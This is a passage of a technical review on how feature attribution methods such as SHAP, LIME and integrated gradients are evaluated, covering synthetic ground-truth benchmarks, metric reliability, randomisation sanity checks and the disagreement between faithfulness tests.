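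*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that these tests can provide only certain kinds of ground truth. They establish which region the model needs, but not how much each pixel in that region contributes. Computing MSE would require an exact score for each pixel.

### Data with a known distribution

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, released XAI-Bench, a set of artificial datasets whose distributions are known exactly. They trained a model on the data and used the known distribution to compute conditional expectations for that model. These gave them several perturbation tests and exact conditional Shapley values, which they used as the reference instead of the function that generated the labels.

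The table shows results for a neural network trained on features with a correlation of 0.5. SHAPR estimates conditional Shapley values, MAPLE fits local linear models, and breakDown adds up the effects of features in a greedily chosen order. Faithfulness here is the correlation between the scores and the change in output when a conditional expectation replaces each feature. Monotonicity is the share of steps at which adding the next feature changes the output at least as much as adding the previous one.

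| Test | Random scores | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | breakDown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with exact Shapley values | 0.00 | 0.81 | **0.93** | 0.71 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
| Faithfulness (high is better) | 0.00 | 0.65 | **0.80** | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Infidelity (low is better) | 0.114 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.053 | **0.019** | 0.126 |
| Monotonicity (high is better) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 | **0.56** |

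The method that correlated worst with the Shapley values did best on monotonicity, although monotonicity barely separated any method from random scores. SHAPR leads on the first row partly by definition, because SHAP estimates marginal values.

Liu and colleagues also varied the correlation between features. On a linear dataset with independent features, most methods had a faithfulness above 0.9. Faithfulness generally fell as the correlation rose, and LIME's fell by as much as 90% at a correlation of 0.99.

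The test itself may cause part of this fall. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, each nearly determines the other, so replacing one with its conditional expectation changes it by only about 14% as much as when the features are independent. The measured effect then depends on the small part of the feature that the other cannot predict, which has a correlation of only 0.14 with the feature's value. Exact marginal Shapley values for a linear model would therefore also do badly. The test does not make every method do worse, though, since MAPLE stayed fairly stable on two other datasets.

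### Networks built by hand

In *XAI-Units*, a more recent benchmark, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the networks' weights by hand, so there is no doubt about how each network uses its features. They compare the benchmark to unit testing in software, where each test checks one small piece of behaviour. One network computes a weighted sum, another has features that cancel each other, and a third has a categorical feature that changes the weight of a continuous one. The default measure is MSE where exact true scores are available. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data. Each cell of the table gives the MSE on the hand-built network, then on the trained one.

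| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 |
| LIME, linear regression | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 |

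Even with a hand-built network, the benchmark's designers have to decide how to divide an effect that two features produce together. Lee and colleagues do this by setting features to zero in a fixed order. Suppose a continuous feature equals 2, and its weight is 3 when a categorical feature is 1 and 1 when the categorical feature is 0. If the categorical feature is 1, the output is 6. The benchmark removes the continuous feature first, which reduces the output to zero, so the true scores are 6 for the continuous feature and 0 for the categorical one. The Shapley values are 4 and 2, so an exact Shapley attribution would have an MSE of 4. Gradient × input gives the continuous feature 3 × 2 = 6, which matches its true score.

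For cancelling features, the benchmark removes the cancelling feature first, so if one feature would add 2 but another cancels it, the true scores are 2 and −2. The Shapley values are 1 and −1, which gives an MSE of 1, while the gradient methods score both features 0, which gives an MSE of 4. In the benchmark's results, the gradient methods' error was about three times that of Shapley sampling. This higher error reflects a real weakness in the gradient methods, because scoring both features 0 hides the conflict between them.

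KernelSHAP's poor results are more likely due to too few samples than to its use of a linear model to explain nonlinear behaviour, which is the cause Lee and colleagues give. KernelSHAP converges to the Shapley values for nonlinear models too, and Shapley sampling estimates the same values with much less error.

The benchmark also uncovered a software error. In one network, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions backwards through the network, should give these features zero attribution, but the version in the widely used Captum library gave them a mean squared attribution of 62.9. The library applied a normalisation step at the wrong stage, and correcting this reduced the mean squared attribution to zero.

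Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama language model to answer with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They scored each attribution method by roughly the share of positive attribution it gave to that word. Removing one token at a time scored 0.08, Shapley sampling 0.06 and integrated gradients −0.01. They then trained a second version more aggressively, which lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems to 8%, compared with about 50% for the first. The scores rose to 1.00, 0.67 and 0.04. The methods ranked in the same order for both models, but the scores changed so much that it is unclear how far the first model also relied on the rest of the prompt.

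### Noise features and ties

The gap between the data and the trained model matters most when a benchmark penalises attributions to noise. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) proposes a fast attribution method and tests it on three artificial tasks, each with 20 features and three classes. The method filters the gradient before multiplying it by the input, keeping mainly the directions in which the network's gradients are large across the training data. The table gives the Spearman correlation with the planted scores and the share of the attribution that falls on noise features.

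| Method | Linear task: Spearman | Linear task: noise share | Interaction task: Spearman | Interaction task: noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

On the third task, which is nonlinear and uses few features, AGOP-IxG and SHAP had almost equal Spearman correlations, at 0.516 and 0.511. But AGOP-IxG put only 24% of its attribution on noise features, compared with 41% for SHAP. AGOP-IxG was also at least 350 times faster than SHAP on all three tasks.

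The noise features do not affect the true function, but they may well affect the network. Katakam added noise to the labels, and the networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training data, compared with 84% to 85% on test data for the two nonlinear tasks. Fitting labels that differ from the true function's output requires some other way to tell those examples apart, and a network can use the noise features for this. Katakam accepts that attributions to noise may be correct for misclassified inputs and leaves those inputs out, but such attributions could also be correct for inputs that the network classifies correctly.

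The results for gradient × input support this suspicion. On the two nonlinear tasks, the planted scores are the gradient times the input, computed on the true function. Gradient × input applies the same formula to the network, and software computes the network's gradients exactly. Its noise share of 0.54 on the interaction task therefore comes from the network's actual response to small changes in the noise features near the inputs tested, not from approximation error. A filter that removes this response may make the scores describe the true function more accurately but the network less accurately.

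Using gradients to define the correct attributions also puts SHAP at a disadvantage. *InstaSHAP* (2025) calls gradient-like tests ill-posed for SHAP, which does not measure the slope near the input. If a model squares a feature whose value is 2, the gradient times the input is 8, but moving the feature from 0 to 2 raises the output by 4.

The many true zeros create a separate problem for Spearman correlation. On the linear task, 15 of the 20 true scores are zero, so those features all share rank 13. Most methods give them small but different scores, and cannot reproduce the tie. Even with the top five features in the right order, the highest possible correlation is

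√(385/665) ≈ 0.76

where 385 and 665 are the sums of squared deviations of the ranks with and without the ties. AGOP-IxG's 0.71 is therefore close to the maximum. If the planted scores on the sparse task also concern only the predicted class, two or three of them are nonzero and the maximum falls to between 0.52 and 0.62, so 0.516 is a better result than it seems. A method that returns exact zeros can escape this limit. MSE hardly reacts to the ties, since giving each of the 15 features a score of 0.001 would add less than 0.000001.

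Katakam also tests his own method on tasks and measures he chose, as researchers who propose attribution methods often do. A method scores well on the noise share by doing what his filter was designed to do. He does report a less favourable result from ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, which he ran on two real datasets. AGOP-IxG came last on Adult, although all five methods were within 0.007 of one another.

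### What a failure establishes

If an attribution disagrees with the expected answer in these tests, either the attribution or the model may be at fault. Rahnama (2023) calls this the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. *Position* (2024) adds that a mismatch caused by the model can be interesting in itself, and that some decisions may have several equally valid explanations. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a way to judge attributions that needs no ideal explanation.

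Rahnama considers scores read directly from simple models the most reasonable option, because they leave no doubt about what the model learned. Hand-built networks have the same advantage. The usual objection is that people need attributions for complex models, and a method that does well on a simple model may not do well on those. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues accept this but defend their test as a way to reject bad methods early, since a method that fails on a simple model is unlikely to be accurate on a complex one.

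That defence is sound if the method was designed to compute the scores it failed to match. DeepLIFT's error in Captum meets this condition, because the irrelevant features could not affect the prediction and DeepLIFT is designed to give such features a score of zero. Shapley sampling's error on interacting features does not meet it, because exact Shapley values would also have counted as wrong. Passing one of these tests is much weaker evidence than failing one. KernelSHAP had no measurable error on the hand-built weighted sum, but it had the largest error of the five methods in the table when features cancelled each other.

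## Whether attribution benchmarks can be trusted

Most models that people want to explain have no known correct attributions to compare against, so researchers rank attribution methods on benchmarks, which combine chosen models, datasets and tests. Critics argue that these rankings are too unstable to guide the choice of method. A method can come first in one set-up and last in another, and some tests give good scores to attributions that don't depend on the model.

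### Reliability across images

Psychologists also have to measure things without knowing the true values, so they check whether a measure is reliable, meaning it gives consistent results. A measure must be reliable to be valid, though a reliable one can still measure the wrong thing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to perturbation tests for image classifiers.

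They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and explained its predictions for 10,000 test images with four attribution methods: the size of the gradient, gradient × input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance backwards through the network. They also included an edge detector, which outlines objects without using the network.

One of their tests replaces single pixels and correlates each pixel's score with the drop in output. Two others replace up to 100 pixels in order, starting with either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored, and average the drop. For each test, Tomsett and colleagues asked whether different images ranked the attribution methods in the same order. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

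α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and an α of 0 means that the rankings agree no more than by chance. The table gives the results without the edge detector.

| Test | Pixels replaced with the average colour | Pixels replaced with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Highest-scored first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
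| Lowest-scored first | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the whole study was 0.48, with the edge detector included.

The best method also depended on the test. When the highest-scored pixels were replaced first, gradient × input or SHAP did best, depending on the replacement colour. When the lowest-scored pixels were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient × input did worst. Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information. The other is that gradient × input and SHAP give some pixels negative scores, so this test removes those pixels first. Removing evidence against a class should raise the output, but the output had little room to rise on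 the 59% of images where the network was already more than 99% confident. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, both methods beat random scores.

A low α is weaker evidence against a test than it appears. Suppose a test compares two methods, and one wins on a share p of a large number of images. Then α = (2p − 1)². If one method wins on 60% of images, α is only 0.04, but with 10,000 images there is almost no doubt about which method wins more often. For α to reach 0.65, the same method would have to win on about 90% of images. The winner may also vary between images because each method really is better on some of them. If we scored two equally good Shapley estimators by their MSE to exact values, α would be close to zero even though the MSE measured every error perfectly.

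The low values matter to someone who has to rely on the explanation of a single image, because a method's average performance is a poor guide to how well it did on that image. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network on one dataset, so they call their results an illustration of what can go wrong.

### Changing the test

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three measures on five tabular datasets. PGI is the average change in output after adding noise to the top k features. The ablation test perturbs features in order of their scores and records how the model's performance falls. Bottleneck distance summarises the shape of the cloud of points formed by a method's attributions and compares it with the shapes from other methods. They used each measure to rank 13 sets of attributions (three methods with four baselines each, plus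 random scores) and found little consensus among the rankings.

The disagreement is mainly with bottleneck distance. For each of the five datasets, ablation and PGI ranked the same top three attributions in the same order, while the top threes by bottleneck distance included only four of those 15 choices. Bottleneck distance measures how much a method resembles the others, so if most of the candidates are poor, it will probably rank a poor one highest, as Barr and colleagues acknowledge. They also report discrepancies between ablation and PGI over the full rankings. If those lie below the top three, they matter less to someone choosing the best method.

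Their other experiment is stronger evidence against PGI. They took the correct attributions for a logistic regression and replaced a growing share of them with attributions from other inputs. Scores on a sound measure should get steadily worse as this share rises. Ablation scores did, but bottleneck distance hardly changed until more than half of the attributions had been replaced, and PGI did not change consistently in either direction.

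This is probably because of how PGI perturbs features. In a linear model, adding noise to a feature changes the output by the noise times the coefficient, whatever the feature's value. The average change depends only on which features the attributions select, so swapping attributions between inputs doesn't change it. Logistic regression applies a curve to the linear output, so PGI can change slightly, but that change doesn't reflect the quality of the attributions.

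PGI also depends on k. On Spambase, an email dataset with 57 features, three different baselines for integrated gradients ranked first in turn as k increased, with the top baseline changing after k = 11 and k = 41. With one kind of noise, random scores beat one of the real attributions.

A test of another property, such as stability, can reward an attribution that contains no information. In *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) point out that a common stability test gives a perfect score to any method that returns the same attribution for every image. Their results for stability, correctness and plausibility often disagreed. We should expect some disagreement, because a correct explanation will look implausible if the model relies on something people would not expect.

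### Changing the dataset or the network

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, tested 14 attribution methods on eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Most pairs of tests correlated weakly, and the best method depended on the dataset. For example, DeepSHAP, a slower method based on DeepLIFT, beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images by most tests, but on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT won on a majority of images by almost every test.

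Gevaert and colleagues found more similar results between versions of the same test that replaced pixels in different ways, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.92 on ImageNet. But Picard and colleagues found that the baseline greatly changed how deletion ranked attribution methods. These findings are compatible because Gevaert and colleagues correlated scores across images for one method at a time. Two versions of a test can rank images similarly for each method and still rank the methods differently.

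Duan, Li and colleagues compared rankings of attribution methods in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024). They applied eight methods to 13 combinations of network and dataset, and removed either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored pixels first, which gave 26 test cases. They called two rankings strongly correlated if their Spearman correlation was above 0.8.

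| What changed between the two rankings | Strongly correlated |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 comparisons |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 comparisons |
| Which pixels went first | 0 of 9 comparisons |

The rankings changed little between training stages of the same network, so the inconsistency is not just random variation. Other researchers had designed ROAD, a way of filling in removed pixels, to make the two removal orders agree, but it did not produce a strong correlation in any case Duan and colleagues tried.

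A threshold of 0.8 is strict for a ranking of eight methods. If one method falls from second place to sixth and the other seven keep their order, the correlation is 0.76. The table shows that a result from one network is a poor guide to the exact order on another, but it does not show that most rankings were unrelated.

Duan and colleagues respond with Meta-Rank, a leaderboard that combines all 26 cases. The difference between two methods' scores is the log-odds that one ranks above the other in a test case. Gradient × input came first with 2.32 and integrated gradients second with 2.07. With that gap, gradient × input would rank higher in about 56% of cases, so a developer with one particular network would have little reason to prefer it. The combined score also weights both removal orders equally, although they may test different things.

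### Randomising the model

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simpler check. An evaluator replaces a network's trained parameters with random ones and computes the attributions again. An attribution that describes what the network learned should change, so low similarity between the old and new attributions counts as a pass. One version measures similarity by the absolute value of the Spearman rank correlation. A value near zero is therefore a good result in this check, whereas a high rank correlation is good when researchers compare an attribution with a reference.

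Random noise passes this check. The Spearman correlation between two random rankings of d features has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(d − 1). For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the standard deviation is about 0.004.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove a related result for another version of the check, which uses the structural similarity index (SSIM). For matching patches A and B of the two attributions, a standard form of the index is

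SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is the average score in a patch, σ² is the variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small positive constants. The theorem holds the average scores fixed and assumes that the covariance is not negative. The second factor is then smallest when the covariance is zero, so uncorrelated noise minimises the expected absolute SSIM. If negative covariance is allowed, noise may no longer be the exact minimum, but it still gets a very low score.

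Undersampled Shapley estimates would probably pass the randomisation test too. In Yang's experiments, two runs of KernelSHAP with 25 samples barely agreed on how to rank the words for the same classifier, so a low correlation after randomisation would not show whether the scores depend on the parameters. Comparing the correlation between models with the correlation between repeated runs on one model would reveal this problem.

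Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising a network should not always change a faithful attribution completely. Evaluators often randomise from the last layer backwards. If the untouched early layers do not respond to some part of the image, the output cannot depend on that part, so it should score zero both before and after randomisation. In a ResNet-34, a network with connections that skip over layers, the outputs before and after randomising a layer were still substantially correlated. Attributions that showed no similarity at all before and after would therefore misrepresent these networks.

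This helps explain why Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals, did badly on the randomisation check but beat several gradient methods on an occlusion test. It may not be the whole explanation, because Guided Backpropagation still failed on all eight datasets when Gevaert and colleagues randomised the entire network, which removes the problem of untouched early layers.

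The check's result can also depend on the dataset. XRAI, which scores regions of an image, passed on MNIST but failed on other datasets. The pass mark is also somewhat arbitrary. Gevaert and colleagues used a correlation of 0.2 in their main results and 0.05 in a worked example. They use the check only to discard methods before further testing, which is reasonable because a failure can reveal a real problem, but a pass is almost no evidence of accuracy.

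### Testing the tests

Supporters of benchmarks reply that researchers can find the bad tests and stop using them. In 2023, Anna Hedström and colleagues proposed MetaQuantus, a general procedure for doing this. It makes small changes to the input or the model, which should hardly affect a good test's results, and then disruptive changes, which should affect them clearly. For both kinds of change, it examines the scores and the ranking of attribution methods. Barr and colleagues' experiment with misplaced attributions uses similar logic, and it distinguished ablation from PGI.

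When attributions are compared with a reference, Spearman correlation can be too sensitive to small errors, since errors of 0.002 can reverse the order of three nearly tied features. It can also fail to detect large errors, since doubling every reference score still gives a correlation of 1. MSE increases with the squared size of the errors, but it can stay low when features with small scores are in the wrong order.

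A test can pass such checks without measuring the right thing. For example, a test that ranked attribution methods alphabetically would have an α of 1. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which applies two of Tomsett and colleagues' reliability checks to new measures for image explanations, also treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. MetaQuantus is stricter, because it also checks whether a test reacts to disruptive changes, which an alphabetical ranking would not. But even a test that reacted sensibly to every change could measure something other than what the user wants to know.

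### Tests that answer different questions

Shanklin and colleagues argue that disagreement between tests is what we should expect, because "faithfulness" leaves several choices open. They describe a test by three components:

- **Comparisons:** the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model.
- **Assessment:** what counts as a good result for each altered input.
- **Aggregation:** how the evaluator combines the results into one number, usually with an average or a correlation.

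They write eight existing tests in this form and sort them into three families.

| Family | What the test expects of the attribution | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The scores predict or track changes in the output | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Changing the top features changes the output | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
| Retained support and invariance | The top features are enough for a high output, or changing the others has little effect | Sufficiency, insertion, PGU |

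Any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two attributions in opposite orders. The proof includes a four-feature example in which each of these tests gives its best score to a different attribution. The reversals do not require a strange model, since adding a feature never lowers the output of the model in the example, and dividing that output by 20 gives a valid probability. Better measurement would not remove the reversals either, because the scores in the example contain no sampling error.

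Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement. People may have different ideas of what faithfulness is, make the same idea precise in different ways, or estimate the same precise quantity with different amounts of error. Shanklin and colleagues think the eight tests mostly differ in the second way. An evaluator then has to justify a test by the explanation's claims, any rules about what it must disclose, and its purpose, as in their analysis of loan refusals.

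Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that attribution methods themselves always rest on assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report choices such as the value function and the baseline.

This explains why different tests disagree, but it leaves much of the sceptics' evidence unexplained. Duan and colleagues found different rankings when they applied the *same* test to different networks and datasets. Those differences could be real, because a method may suit one network better than another, but even then no one can carry a ranking over to a new problem.

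The edge detector succeeded because it identified pixels that the network didn't need, even though it did so without using the network. The test result was correct for those pixels, but an evaluator would be wrong to conclude that edge detection is a good way to explain classifiers in general.

### Defining the problem first

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, preprint 2024, journal version 2026) argues that researchers should formally define the problem an explanation is supposed to solve, then design methods and tests for that problem. One of its main criticisms is that popular methods give importance to features that are statistically independent of what the model predicts.

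Suppose a medical measurement is the sum of a disease signal and background interference, and a second sensor records only the interference. A model can recover the signal exactly by subtracting the second measurement from the first. The second measurement contains no information about the disease on its own, but the model can't recover the signal exactly without it.

Suppose the signal and the interference are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A patient with a signal of 1 and interference of 2 has measurements of 3 and 2.

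| | First measurement | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, marginal sampling | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley value, conditional sampling | 1.25 | −0.25 |

A developer could correctly conclude from these scores that the model uses the second sensor, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that the sensor detects the disease, however accurately the scores were estimated. The example therefore shows why a benchmark has to specify which of these questions it tests, but it does not show that the Shapley values are wrong.

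Others want to change the research programme itself. In 2026, Saleh Afroogh and a large group of co-authors called for "an overdue paradigm shift" and "post-XAI research directions" in the subtitle of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. Shanklin and colleagues cite the paper among criticisms that the field lacks adequate theory. Its authors include Haufe and David Alvarez-Melis, who helped to propose the single-pixel test that Tomsett and colleagues found unreliable. In a 2023 talk, *Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations*, Adebayo said the evidence suggested that these methods were ineffective despite a great deal of research, and named faithfulness as a key challenge.

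### How far the criticisms reach a Shapley reference

Comparisons with a Shapley reference avoid some of these problems because the target is fixed. Evaluators who use the same model, input and value function, and compute the reference exactly, must get the same MSE for the same attribution. If MSE and Spearman correlation then give conflicting results, comparing the attribution scores with the reference shows why.

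MSE to exact Shapley values also fits Shanklin and colleagues' scheme, because among attributions with the right total, it gives the same ranking as infidelity with KernelSHAP's weights. A Shapley reference is therefore one choice within the correspondence family, and it needs a justification like any other. Having a fixed target does not provide one.

Sampled references also have a reliability problem because they change from run to run, as Yang's experiments showed. Psychologists check whether a test gives the same result when someone takes it twice, but Tomsett and colleagues saw no need for this because their methods and model were deterministic. An evaluator can measure the instability of sampled references by computing some of them twice, though this can't show whether deletion is the right test.

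An exact reference ensures that a benchmark result is correct for the problem tested, but the best Shapley estimator can differ for another dataset or model. Developers of estimators therefore need to test on problems like those their users have.

### Evidence from use

The evidence for a benchmark would be stronger if its scores predicted how well people do with the attributions. Barr and colleagues cite user studies in which explanations did not necessarily help people in particular applications. In a larger study reported in 2022, with 1,150 participants, Julien Colin and colleagues tested whether attributions helped people detect a classifier's bias, work out its strategy on an unfamiliar task, and understand its mistakes. How much each method helped varied widely between the tasks, so no single ranking could have predicted success on all of them.

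Researchers studying Shapley estimators could give developers models with known faults and ask them to find the faults. They would randomly assign each developer to receive exact Shapley values, estimates of varying accuracy, random scores, or no attributions. If developers with exact values did no better than those with no attributions, closeness to exact values would have little practical value for that task, whichever metric was used. If they did better, the researchers could check which of MSE, Spearman correlation and top-k agreement best predicted the success of developers who had estimates.

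The comparison would need many estimators or many separate debugging problems. With only eight estimators, a Spearman correlation between benchmark scores and success would have to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. The researchers should also choose the measure on one group of problems and confirm it on another, since Duan and colleagues found that rankings often change between datasets.

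Gevaert and colleagues object that user studies are difficult to set up, subjective, and hard to generalise. Counting the faults people find is less subjective than asking whether they like an explanation, but the other two objections remain. Nobody can run such a study for every model, but a few good ones could still establish which easily computed measures are worth using for a given task.
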